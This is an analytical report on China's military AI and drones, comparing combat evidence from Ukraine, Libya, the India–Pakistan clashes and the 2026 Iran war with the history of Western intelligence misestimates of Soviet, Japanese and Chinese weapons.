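The advantage may grow as batteries improve. The Pentagon reports that Chinese institutes have tested drones with new power sources for longer flights. One Chinese organisation expects small-scale production of solid-state batteries by 2027. These batteries store more energy and work better in extreme temperatures.

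China's weapons purchases are also rising. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) reports a Washington consultancy's estimate that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does. As with total budgets, this comparison depends heavily on how the consultancy converted yuan into dollars.

Camera-drone factories are only part of what a military drone force needs. The drones also need warheads and radio links that resist jamming, and units need pilots, repair workshops and software that engineers update as the enemy adapts. Russia and Ukraine both went from civilian to military drones within a few years, and Russia did so with a much weaker electronics industry than China's. China could probably do it faster once it decided to, but its forces would have to learn in the first months of a war what Russian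 and Ukrainian crews have learned over years.

The PLA may also be preparing for the wrong kind of drone war. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that the PLA has invested so heavily in AI swarms and large reconnaissance drones that it may overlook what cheap, expendable drones have done in Ukraine and the Middle East. This criticism has merit but can be taken too far. CSET found that the PLA is also requesting large quantities of small, cheap drones. And the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, well beyond the range of most small frontline drones, so larger aircraft make more sense for China than for Ukraine.

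### What the September 2025 parade showed

China's military parade in September 2025 included ground robots, underwater drones and uncrewed jets designed to fly beside piloted aircraft. Officials said beforehand that all the equipment on display was in active service. A parade can't confirm that, because it doesn't show the software or how many of each system a unit has. In November 2025 the air force released footage of the GJ-11 stealth drone flying with piloted J-20 and J-16D aircraft. The footage is better evidence that the aircraft can fly together, but it doesn't show how autonomous the drone was.

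China is also testing ways to launch many drones at once. In December 2025 the state-owned manufacturer AVIC first flew the Jiutian, a large uncrewed aircraft that its makers say can carry and release smaller drones. A first flight doesn't test whether the smaller drones can coordinate an attack while an enemy jams them.

The next table separates equipment that the PLA has in service from equipment that it is still testing or has only shown.

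| System | Best public evidence | In service? |
|---|---|---|
| TB-001 large drone | Purchase by the PLA from Tengden | Yes |
| Reconnaissance satellites | Satellites in orbit, counted by the Pentagon | Yes |
| GJ-11 stealth drone | Parade and flights with piloted aircraft | Officially yes, but its autonomy is unclear |
| Ground robots and large underwater drones | Parade and procurement requests | Officially yes for those on parade, with numbers and performance unclear |
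| Swarms that find and attack targets together | Procurement requests and development contracts | No public confirmation |
| Jiutian | First flight in December 2025 | No public confirmation |
| New fighters that direct uncrewed aircraft | Prototype flights in December 2024 | No; the Pentagon expects them by 2035 |

None of these systems has advanced beyond "demonstrated", the second of the four stages, as an AI weapon in the PLA. The TB-001 and the satellites work and are in service, but operators can fly a large drone by remote control and analysts can study satellite images by eye. Their use is therefore little evidence of how well China's military AI works.

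### Purges, false records and party control

The Chinese leader Xi Jinping has removed dozens of generals since 2023, officially for corruption. By the Pentagon's count, the Communist Party had removed or was investigating eight of the 42 military members elected to its Central Committee in October 2022. In *Is China's military as strong as it looks?*, Culver, Czin and Hass (2026) argue that Xi's main aim is absolute political control of the PLA.

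The purges have also reached the people who make weapons. At least 26 current and former managers at state arms suppliers lost their posts or came under investigation in 2024. The chief designer of the J-20 fighter came under investigation in January 2025. Cases against civilian managers move slowly. The head of AVIC lost his job in March 2023 but was formally arrested only two years later. Companies are unlikely to take many technical risks while more of their managers could be arrested.

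Party policy encourages officers to buy AI from private companies but also makes it risky. In July 2024 party leaders called for closer cooperation between civilian companies and the military, and in the same resolution told inspectors to look harder for collusion between the private and public sectors. An officer who chooses an unknown start-up therefore risks an investigation if the product fails. The number of public AI contracts still grew in 2024, during the purges, so any fear of investigation had not visibly reduced small purchases by then. It may have had more effect on larger programmes, which the public contracts don't cover.

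False reporting could do more lasting damage to AI. The Pentagon links corruption to missile silos with lids that did not work properly. *Peace Disease*, an assessment for CSIS by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), also lists falsified training certificates, fabricated maintenance records and false reports of proficiency among the possible effects of corruption. Software that predicts when an aircraft will break down learns from maintenance records, and software that forecasts a battle needs accurate data on how well units fight. If the data are false, the software will give bad advice, possibly with high confidence. The PLA will also learn little from its quick trials if officers report every one as a success.

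Party control also slows decisions. A PLA unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the party. Jones and colleagues think this arrangement could cause disagreement in combat and discourage officers from taking initiative. Timothy Heath of the research organisation RAND makes a similar argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall*, pointing to the many approvals a commander needs. AI can cut the time needed to find a target from hours to minutes, but the gain is small if the commander then waits for permission to fire.

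Jones and colleagues also expect the PLA to have trouble with dynamic targeting, which means finding and attacking targets that were not in the original plan, then checking the results. Many of the PLA's AI requests seem designed to improve how it finds and attacks these targets, but few deal with checking the results.

*Peace Disease* draws partly on interviews with military operators from the United States, Taiwan and other countries that have dealt with the PLA directly. These operators have seen more of the PLA's behaviour than most analysts have, but mainly in peacetime and as rivals. The paper also deliberately looks for weaknesses because, it argues, most work on the PLA concentrates on strengths. It stresses that the PLA is improving almost everywhere and that any military, including the American one, would struggle in a war between major powers.

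Some specialists think critics overstate the effects of politics and corruption on the PLA. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) disputes the argument that indoctrination and corruption must make the PLA ineffective. The Pentagon expects the purges to disrupt the PLA in the short term but thinks they could make it more capable later if they remove the causes of corruption. It also admits that it is hard to tell how much the purges have affected China's progress so far.

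The Pentagon is similarly careful about Taiwan, although its summary sounds more definite. In the summary, it writes that Beijing expects to be able to win a war over the island before 2028. Later in the document, it judges that as of 2024 Chinese leaders were still unsure whether the PLA could seize the island while holding off the United States. These statements are compatible, because leaders can have a goal without being sure they will reach it, but readers who see only the summary may think China has already reached the goal.

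AI could appeal to Chinese leaders because they distrust their officers. A decision-support system would let headquarters see more of the battle and give more detailed orders, which suits a party that wants tight control. CSET warns that the PLA may be tempted to use such systems to replace experienced officers rather than assist them. Someone still has to notice when the software has misidentified a decoy as a ship, and an inexperienced officer who fears contradicting headquarters is poorly suited to that task. If jamming cuts the link to headquarters, that officer will also have to decide alone.

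## What do combat records say about Chinese, American and European systems?

China has no public combat record with military AI. Foreign buyers have used Chinese drones, fighters and missiles in several wars, but nobody has shown that AI played a part. American and European systems have seen more use. Several of these drones did much worse in Ukraine than their makers had promised. In 2026, the United States used AI to propose targets on a large scale in its war with Iran.

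| Record | What it tested | Was AI or autonomy tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese drones in the Middle East and Africa | Aircraft, weapons, data links, the buyer's maintenance | No sign of it |
| Chinese jets and missiles in Pakistan, May 2025 | Long-range missiles, shared radar data, air defence | No public evidence of it |
| PLA exercises and simulations | Procedures and planning software | Partly, but with no real enemy |
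| American and European drones in Ukraine | Navigation, radio links and guidance under jamming | Yes, for some drones |
| American LUCAS drones in Iran | Long-range attack, mainly on fixed targets | Very little |
| American Maven software in Iran | Rapid choice of targets | Yes, but without published error rates |

### What a trial leaves out

The HX-2, a strike drone from the German start-up Helsing, hit 15 of 17 targets at an exercise in Lithuania, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. At the front in Ukraine it hit five of 14, according to a Ukrainian document described in Militarnyi's *WELT*. Both samples are tiny, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap between 88 and 36 percent. The exercise seems to have come after the Ukrainian tests, so Helsing may have fixed some faults in between.

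Russian air defences caused few of the misses. The main problems were unstable video, difficulty acquiring targets and touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine paused further orders, and that Bloomberg's sources also said the drone had trouble taking off and lacked some of its AI components. Helsing rejected many of these findings, according to the Kyiv Post, and Germany's defence ministry said its management had not approved the presentation Bloomberg had seen.

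DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) gives a later eyewitness account of a Ukrainian crew using an HX-2 near Pokrovsk. The crew had picked a day with a good forecast, but the motor failed at the first launch and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. Then clouds came in, the pilot could not navigate properly, and the crew gave up. On its next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. The HX-2's software can propose a target, but the pilot has to confirm it before the drone flies on by itself. The crew's commander said the drone could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed.

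Recognition software also has a shorter range at the front than in ideal conditions. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian drones recognise targets at an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in ideal conditions. A demonstration on a clear day could therefore show twice the range that the software averages in combat.

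An opponent can also change its radio links after a trial. After Russia lost access to the Starlink satellite network in 2026, it turned to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay signals to one another, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). A jammer that had passed every test against the earlier links might do little against a mesh network.

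### Chinese drones in other countries' wars

Supply is the hardest wartime condition to reproduce in a trial, and supply problems grounded Iraq's Chinese drones. Iraq flew the CH-4B, a large armed drone similar to the American Reaper, on at least 260 strikes against the Islamic State between October 2015 and February 2018, according to The War Zone's *Only One Of Iraq's Chinese CH-4B Drones Is Mission Capable*. By 2019 only one of more than ten was fit for missions. Binnie (2021) cites a Pentagon inspector's finding that the fleet had not flown since September 2019 because it was waiting for parts from China.

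Algeria decided against the CH-4 after two crashed during evaluation flights in 2013 and 2014, according to Warrior Maven's *Chinese drones are going to war all over the Middle East*. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale in 2019, reportedly because its air force was unhappy with their performance.

An executive at the manufacturer gave China Daily a different account, saying it had delivered more than 100 CH-4s abroad at prices over 30 percent below those of comparable Western drones. He also quoted an army aviation commander in the Middle East who praised the drones and the support staff. This is weak evidence because it comes from the seller and appeared in a state newspaper, but the Iraqi failures aren't entirely China's fault. Janes reports that Iraq's fleet of more than ten American-made ScanEagle drones flew only two sorties in the period under review. Iraq's Russian Su-25 jets were also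 grounded in early 2021 for lack of parts and money.

The Wing Loong II, another large Chinese drone, had a better record in Libya. In 2019, UN experts wrote that it gave the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar a "significant tactical advantage", according to Defense Mirror's *Libyan War Claimed 25 Large military Drones in 2020*. It could carry more than eight times the weight of explosives that the rival Turkish Bayraktar TB2 could, and its satellite link covered the whole country. The United Arab Emirates, which backed Haftar, carried out more than 850 drone strikes and Turkey about 250, but these totals don't show what the strikes hit. Opponents also shot down Wing Loongs over Libya and Yemen.

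Some of this experience is relevant to the PLA, which has flown its own version of the Wing Loong II since 2018, according to Army Recognition's *The Wing Loong II Drone and China's rise*, though the PLA would be nearer to the factory than Iraq was. But operators controlled these drones remotely, and none of these accounts mentions AI that recognised or chose targets. The export record is therefore useful for judging Chinese aircraft and after-sales service, but is little help in judging Chinese AI.

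### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The best combat evidence about modern Chinese weapons comes from four days of fighting between India and Pakistan. On the first night, 7 May 2025, about 110 aircraft fought for an hour without crossing the border. Shah and Patel (2025), in *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear*, report that Pakistani J-10C fighters shot down at least one French-made Rafale with a Chinese PL-15 missile. Indian pilots thought they were out of range because they believed the missile could fly only about 150 kilometres. Pakistani officials said the missile was fired from about 200 kilometres away.

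Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian jets, three of them Rafales, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. In RUSI's *Key Questions about the India-Pakistan Aerial Clashes*, the air power analyst Justin Bronk confirms the loss of one Rafale and one MiG-29 and thinks India probably lost an Su-30 too. He also notes that the remains of several Chinese missiles were found in different parts of Indian-held territory, which suggests that Pakistan fired many at long range and that most missed. Even a very old missile can hit a modern aircraft if the pilot doesn't know it is coming, so the losses alone don't show how good China's PL-15 missile is.

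China's air defence missiles did less well. India repeatedly got missiles past Pakistan's defences, which included the Chinese HQ-9, and on 10 May it said it had struck at least nine air bases and radar sites. The Wire's *Pakistan had tactical victory on first night of Op Sindoor* reports that a study by the Swiss research institute CHPM concluded that India had air superiority by then, though the study acknowledged that many claims on both sides are hard to verify. Small Wars Journal's *Airpower Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) argues instead that Pakistan's response proved its Chinese-origin defences effective. That claim is easier to defend for the first night than for the last, because officials on both sides told Reuters that Indian cruise missiles got through.

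Pakistan's main advantage on 7 May was a network in which a Pakistani data link passed radar pictures from a Swedish-made surveillance plane to the J-10s. According to experts, the J-10s could then keep their own radars off and stay hidden. Neither Reuters nor Bronk reports that AI had any role. The PLA needs to connect sensors to weapons for much of what it wants from AI, but this can be done without AI.

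China's own part in the fighting is disputed. India's deputy army chief said that China gave Pakistan "live inputs" during the battle, but he offered no evidence and Pakistan denied it. Bronk lists Chinese intelligence and command support among the reasons Pakistan did better than India had expected, but leaves open how important Chinese satellites were. If they relayed data to missiles in flight, he writes, the battle was a successful combat test of the long-range methods the PLA would use against American forces. The public doesn't know whether this happened, but if it did, it would be the closest thing to direct combat evidence about the PLA in decades.

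The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a US congressional body, called the fighting a "real-world field experiment" for Chinese arms, according to Dawn's *US report credits Chinese weapons for Pakistan's success in May war*. The commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) later corrected its account of a Chinese disinformation campaign after the battle. Beijing clearly wanted to learn from the fighting, and the head of its air force visited Pakistan in July 2025 to discuss how Pakistani officers had put the network together. But what he learned was secondhand, because Pakistani pilots had done the flying.

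### Exercises and simulations

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* says the PLA also uses detailed war games, predictive models and planning algorithms to make up for its lack of combat experience. These test some of its AI, but a simulated enemy behaves as its programmers expect, so software that wins may have learned only the programmers' assumptions. According to the institute, even the PLA's newspaper has warned that autonomous decision-making may struggle in fast-changing combat.

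Field exercises at least involve real crews and equipment, and outsiders can learn more from them than from parades because Chinese military media often criticise how they go. Heath's RAND paper, *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (2025), cites such criticism of the PLA's ability to make its services fight together. According to The Week's *Is Chinese military just a paper dragon?* (2025), Heath concludes that China's ability to turn its equipment into combat power "remains far from proven". The complaints may also be part of the training, since criticism helps an army learn from its exercises.

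Western war games suggest the opposite. Heath himself notes that Chinese forces often inflict heavy losses on American ones in games about Taiwan. These results are good reason to take the number and range of Chinese missiles seriously, but they aren't evidence about Chinese AI, because a game's designers have to decide beforehand how often each weapon hits and how well each side commands its forces.

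### American and European drones in Ukraine

Many American drones failed in Ukraine, even though they arrived with better credentials than Chinese drones have. The California company Skydio sent hundreds of its best small drones, which drifted off course and got lost under Russian jamming. Ukrainska Pravda's *US worried its drones failed to turn tide in Ukraine* (2024), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that most small drones from American start-ups had not proved effective in combat. Ukrainian units found flaws that years of peacetime tests had missed, according to Espreso, and Skydio went back to redesign its drone.

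AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade loitering munition, objected to the Journal's article. Its *Switchblade's Success in Ukraine* (2024) says that Ukraine was using thousands of the company's drones successfully under heavy jamming. Repeat orders would be some evidence for this, but the company gives no hit rate.

Anduril's Altius drones have performed worse than their reputation suggested. Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024 because they lost their connection and missed targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. In November 2025, two crashed in US Air Force tests, one after falling 2.4 kilometres out of control. Anduril's founder had said that Altius drones destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets", Reuters reports, but the company has sent only about 100 to Ukraine, according to Defence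 Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Both statements could be true if a few drones hit very expensive equipment. The drones' performance also matters to Taiwan, which has bought Anduril drones and received 131 in 2025.

These failures mostly involve radio links, navigation and engines, so they are better evidence about the drones than about the AI on them. For the software itself, CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation makes a Ukrainian drone strike three to four times as likely to succeed. The gain comes from no longer needing a steady radio link or a skilled pilot, so it should be largest where jamming is heavy and crews are new. That makes the multiplier an unreliable guide to other drones on other fronts.

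Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says that software in Ukraine's Delta system spots roughly 70 percent of enemy hardware in drone video, in about 2.2 seconds. He doesn't give a false alarm rate, which an analyst would need before relying on the software. He also says that Ukraine and the American company Palantir built a system that analyses air strikes and helps to plan attacks deep inside Russia, but no results have been published. Buyers currently have little evidence beyond sellers' claims, and the head of one Ukrainian company that sells AI modules for drones has called for standard tests of how such products perform in battle.

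Helsing's earlier HF-1 drone, developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer, also started badly but improved. A senior sergeant near Pokrovsk told DW that the manufacturer responded to feedback and that the HF-1 has since hit more than half of its targets in the area. That figure covers only one unit, but it comes from someone who uses the drone. The sergeant also wanted to keep working with the HX-2.

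### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the largest known combat test of AI decision support. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), American officials said that the Maven Smart System helped identify priority targets and choose weapons for them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and that American forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days. This is strong evidence that the United States can use such software quickly in a real war. But Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that outsiders do not know exactly how commanders used it, and the Pentagon has published no error rate.

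In one well-documented error, a missile hit a primary school in Minab on the first day. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* names 157 of the dead, including 123 children. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site, once a naval building, had changed, and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

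Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said people were at fault. No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. But software that used the same outdated database would make the same mistake faster, and human review didn't help when the reviewers had the same information. A demonstration would not have revealed this problem, because companies demonstrate targeting software with data they have prepared.

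The war was also the first time the US used LUCAS in combat, according to Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026). LUCAS is a cheap American long-range attack drone that costs about $35,000. The US military seems to have used it mainly against fixed targets such as command posts and missile launch sites, which a drone can attack by flying to known coordinates. Army Recognition's *U.S. conducts first combat use of LUCAS kamikaze drone* reports that the military has not disclosed how many it fired or how many arrived. LUCAS has therefore reached the third stage, use in combat, as a drone, but it has no public record as an AI weapon.

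### What became of the Pentagon's drone plans

The Pentagon announced its Replicator Initiative in August 2023 and promised several thousand uncrewed systems within two years. Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that it had delivered hundreds by the deadline. The Congressional Research Service reached the same conclusion, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Congress in June 2025 that the programme had made "enormous strides", as Responsible Statecraft reports. The exact number is classified. Software failures, unreliable hardware and slow manufacturing held the programme back, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by WJBC.

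Since then the Pentagon has kept changing who is in charge of uncrewed systems. In late 2025 it moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under its special forces command, The Washington Times (2025) reports. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a separate manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the department's leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). In September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo of 30 November schedules it to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Creating such a command normally takes an act of Congress.

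Proposed funding has grown much faster than deliveries. The White House asked for $54.6 billion for the Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to PureSource News. Like a Chinese tender, the request is only a plan. About $1 billion of it is in the ordinary budget, and the rest depends on a separate spending bill.

### Do untested forces fail, or learn?

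Nobody knows how often new weapons disappoint, because failures are more newsworthy than equipment that works as expected. Some analysts conclude from records like these that untested forces usually disappoint, and the HX-2, Skydio's drones and the Altius support that view. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes another disappointment, the American rail gun, an electromagnetic cannon that gave promising test results before the US Navy cancelled it in 2021, after 15 years and about $500 million. But the J-10C and PL-15 had never been used in combat before May 2025, and they surprised India on their first night.

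Others expect an untested force backed by a large industry to learn quickly once at war. The HF-1's improvement supports this, as does India's change of tactics within three days of losing its jets. Russia's drone forces are a larger example of such learning. The National Interest's *China's Lack of Military Experience Might Cost It in a Real Fight* (2019) quotes Heath as arguing that China's inexperience "might not matter very much". In 2025 he doubted the PLA mainly because he thinks its purpose is to keep the Communist Party in power.

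Experience from a different kind of war also helps less than one might expect. The United States had been fighting for two decades when its drones faced Russian jamming. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the US military's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a profession while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. Only Russia and Ukraine have years of practice with AI-guided drones under heavy jamming, so China's lack of it puts the PLA at a much greater disadvantage against those two than against most Western armies.

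Fast learning depends on people who report failures and engineers who can fix them. Helsing's engineers, for example, share a support chat with the HX-2 crew. The PLA has a poor record of honest reporting, and it has struggled to recruit from China's best universities, according to RAND researchers cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The PLA would also need time to adapt its weapons. In three days, India could change its tactics but not its missiles, and Helsing was still adapting the HX-2 months after the first complaints. In a war over Taiwan that lasted a few weeks, the PLA would mostly have to fight with the software it started with. China's factories and engineers would matter much more if the war reached a second year.

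## How accurate were past estimates of rival technology?

Outsiders can't yet check most estimates of China's military AI, because the PLA has not used it in a war. Older estimates of Soviet, Japanese and Chinese weapons turned out to contain large errors, some too high and some too low. American intelligence repeatedly expected the Soviet Union to modernise its missiles and bombers faster than it did, but since the 1960s Western agencies have more often underestimated other countries' progress towards nuclear weapons. No study covers enough kinds of technology to show that overestimates are more common in general.

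### Soviet bombers and missiles

The best-documented forecasts are the National Intelligence Estimates, which set out the joint view of the American intelligence agencies. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, compares declassified estimates with what the Soviet Union built. He helped write such estimates at the CIA, so he is partly judging his own colleagues, but his figures come from the documents.

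| Date of forecast | What estimators expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers | Too high |
| 1954–57 | About 700 medium bombers by 1958 | More than twice as many by 1960 | Too low |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 | Too high |
| February 1960 | 250 launchers for medium-range missiles | 709 | Too low |
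| December 1960, Air Force only | Up to 1,200 ICBMs by mid-1965 | 209 | Too high |
| October 1964 | 400–700 ICBMs by mid-1970 | 1,371 | Too low |
| Late 1960s | Up to 7,000 launchers for shooting down missiles | A treaty limited each side to 100 | Too high |
| 1976, Team B | 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | 235 | Too high |

The first row is the "bomber gap", a supposed Soviet lead that caused a public outcry in the United States. CIA analysts had discredited it by 1958 with the help of photographs from U-2 spy planes. The "missile gap" followed almost at once. Before October 1957, intelligence agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, they changed the estimate to 1958 or 1959.

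Army and Navy intelligence consistently gave lower and more accurate estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the CIA, while the Air Force gave much higher ones. Satellite photographs resolved the disagreement in 1961. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who wrote that the United States had about 40 ICBMs when the Soviet Union had four, a missile gap of ten to one in America's favour.

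After the missile gap was disproved, the estimates went from too high to too low. From 1963 the agencies got the current number of Soviet ICBMs right but badly underestimated how many more the Soviet Union would deploy. Even the Air Force, which had been the most alarmed, expected only 600 to 900 by 1970. The 1966 estimate projected at most 1,200 by mid-1976, but the Soviet Union had 1,601.

American estimators erred in both directions. In the same years that they overstated the number of bombers and missiles that could reach the United States, they understated the number of medium-range weapons that could reach Europe and Asia.

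In 1976 the CIA let an outside panel of hard-line critics, known as Team B, write a rival estimate from the same secret data. Team B expected the Soviet Union to field a mobile system for shooting down missiles, which never appeared. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines without using sound, and treated the lack of evidence as ominous. Garthoff judges that nearly all of the panel's criticisms proved wrong.

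Team B's supporters could point to a real failure in the estimates of the 1960s, which had not conveyed how determined the Soviet Union was to build up its forces. This was acknowledged in an internal review of February 1976, which Garthoff reproduces. But Team B projected that build-up into the future just as Soviet leaders were slowing the growth of their military spending.

### The MiG-25 and the Russian army of 2022

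Around 1970, many Western analysts concluded from the Soviet MiG-25's large wings, huge engines and speed records that it was an agile fighter that could outfly anything in the West. In September 1976 the pilot Viktor Belenko defected and landed one at Hakodate in Japan, where American and Japanese specialists took it apart.

The analysts found that the MiG-25 had a heavy airframe made mostly of steel, vacuum tubes in its electronics, and a short combat range. Its designers had built it to climb quickly and chase bombers in a straight line. It could exceed three times the speed of sound, but only at the risk of ruining its engines. The analysts had estimated its speed roughly correctly but misjudged how it would fight. It was still dangerous, and an Iraqi MiG-25 shot down an American F/A-18 on the first night of the 1991 Gulf War.

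American intelligence correctly warned of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 but overestimated the Russian army. General Mark Milley reportedly told members of Congress beforehand that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian forces never took the city, and they left the surrounding region about five weeks after the invasion began.

Some people who thought Russia was weak underestimated its willingness to go to war. An essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, written before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, described Russia's 2014 intervention there as apparently a "one-off" and said there was little substance to the idea that Russia wanted to expand. Its view that Russia had serious economic weaknesses was reasonable, but a country can start a large war without being strong enough to win it quickly.

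Expectations then became too low. During 2022, Western and Ukrainian officials repeatedly suggested that Russia would soon run out of precision missiles, but it expanded production instead. Russia has since built drone forces that would have surprised many who dismissed its army after it failed to take Kyiv.

### Why the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending

In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending in rubles, raising the estimated military share of the economy from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. A Department of Defense (1975) memo had already argued that the share was probably 10–20 percent.

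The CIA calculated most of its ruble estimate by counting Soviet weapons and multiplying by their price. The new figure was higher mainly because the CIA had revised the prices, but many people took it to mean that the Soviet threat had doubled. If analysts count 1,000 tanks and believe each one costs 100,000 rubles, they estimate that the Soviet Union spent 100 million rubles on them. If they then learn that each tank costs 200,000 rubles, the estimate doubles even though the number of tanks hasn't changed.

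The higher price meant that Soviet factories used about twice as much labour and material per weapon as the CIA had thought. Soviet industry was therefore less efficient than the CIA had thought, and the same armed forces placed a heavier burden on the economy. This weakened the Soviet Union over the long run, although it also suggested that its leaders were willing to sacrifice more for military power.

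The CIA may have missed some weapons as well as getting their prices wrong, as critics suspected at the time. They noted that besides doubling its estimate of total spending, the agency had roughly doubled the share that went on equipment and construction, from about 20 percent to about 40 percent. Together, these changes made the estimated cost of equipment and construction about four times as high.

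The CIA separately estimated what Soviet forces would cost at American prices and wages. *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put this at about $120 billion for 1976, a third more than the United States spent. Using American wages makes a large conscript army look expensive, a problem that also affects estimates of China's budget. But wages don't explain the whole gap, because the Soviet figure for 1976 was still about 30 percent higher with personnel costs removed from both sides.

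The CIA next overestimated how fast Soviet defence spending was growing. Its *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) put growth at 4 to 5 percent a year, with spending rising from 40–45 billion rubles in 1970 to 52–57 billion in 1976. The agency kept using a similar growth rate into the early 1980s, and American officials cited it to argue for a larger defence budget. In 1982 CIA analysts found that growth since 1976 had averaged only about 2 percent a year. According to a later history published by the CIA, weapons purchases levelled off from 1975 to 1984.

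Over six years, growth of 4.5 percent a year raises spending by about 30 percent, compared with 13 percent at the lower rate. The CIA had first underestimated how much the Soviet Union spent and then overestimated how fast that spending was growing. Garthoff reports that after the correction, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and other officials stopped mentioning the subject.

### What the United States failed to see coming

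In July 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could test an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably do so by mid-1953. The first test took place on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the date the estimate gave as most probable.

The United States had done better against Nazi Germany. It began its own bomb project partly from fear of a German one, but Germany decided against an all-out effort in 1942. American intelligence eventually established how little the Germans had achieved. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton attributes the difference to organisation, because one general controlled the wartime intelligence effort against Germany, while the later effort against the Soviet Union was divided. This is hard to test with only two cases. Germany was also losing the war, and Allied investigators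 could enter its laboratories as their armies advanced.

In August 1950, within a year of the Soviet test, a CIA memorandum estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs available. Garthoff writes that it had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. The agencies had underestimated how soon the Soviet Union could demonstrate one bomb, then overestimated how soon it could sustain production of many.

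Japanese aircraft were another damaging surprise. Before December 1941, many British and American officers believed that Japan built inferior copies of Western aircraft and had mediocre pilots, despite good evidence to the contrary. In September 1940, thirteen of Japan's new Zero fighters had shot down at least thirteen Chinese fighters in one battle without losing any of their own. Claire Chennault, an American adviser to the Chinese air force, sent home warnings about the Zero, but they had little effect.

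On the first day of the Pacific war, Japanese Zero fighters flew about 800 kilometres from Taiwan to attack American airfields in the Philippines. Some American officers assumed they must have come from nearby carriers. Two days later, Japanese bombers sank the British warships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*. But Japan did not sustain its early lead. It struggled to replace its experienced pilots, and by 1943 newer American fighters outperformed the Zero.

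The clearest recent underestimate was of China's nuclear build-up. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within a decade. In 2021 civilian researchers using commercial satellite photographs found about 300 new missile silos under construction, and in 2022 the Pentagon said the stockpile had already passed 400. The Pentagon now expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although in its 2025 report it put the total in the low 600s and said production had slowed.

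These figures are all American estimates, so part of the apparent growth could come from better counting. Earlier forecasts were much too high. In 1984 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, about twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. American forecasters expected rapid growth during the decades when China was building slowly, and had lowered their expectations by the time it sped up.

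China's 2021 test of a hypersonic weapon, which can manoeuvre and fly at more than five times the speed of sound, also surprised American intelligence, according to the *Financial Times*. The weapon flew around the world before gliding towards a target in China, which it reportedly missed by about 40 kilometres. Milley said the test was "very close" to a Sputnik moment. It was good evidence that Chinese engineers were further ahead than American officials had thought, but it was still only a demonstration. Sputnik was also a real achievement, and the exaggerated forecasts of the missile gap followed it.

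### Robots and the AI race

According to the best-known forecast about Russian military robots, Russia planned to make 30 percent of its combat power robotic by 2025. Western writers have repeated this claim in different forms. A 2017 *Wired* article said that Russia's Military-Industrial Commission wanted 30 percent of military equipment to be robotic by 2025. A Harvard study from the same year gave the goal as 30 percent of combat power by 2030, and included remote-controlled machines. The popular version combines the article's date with the study's wording.

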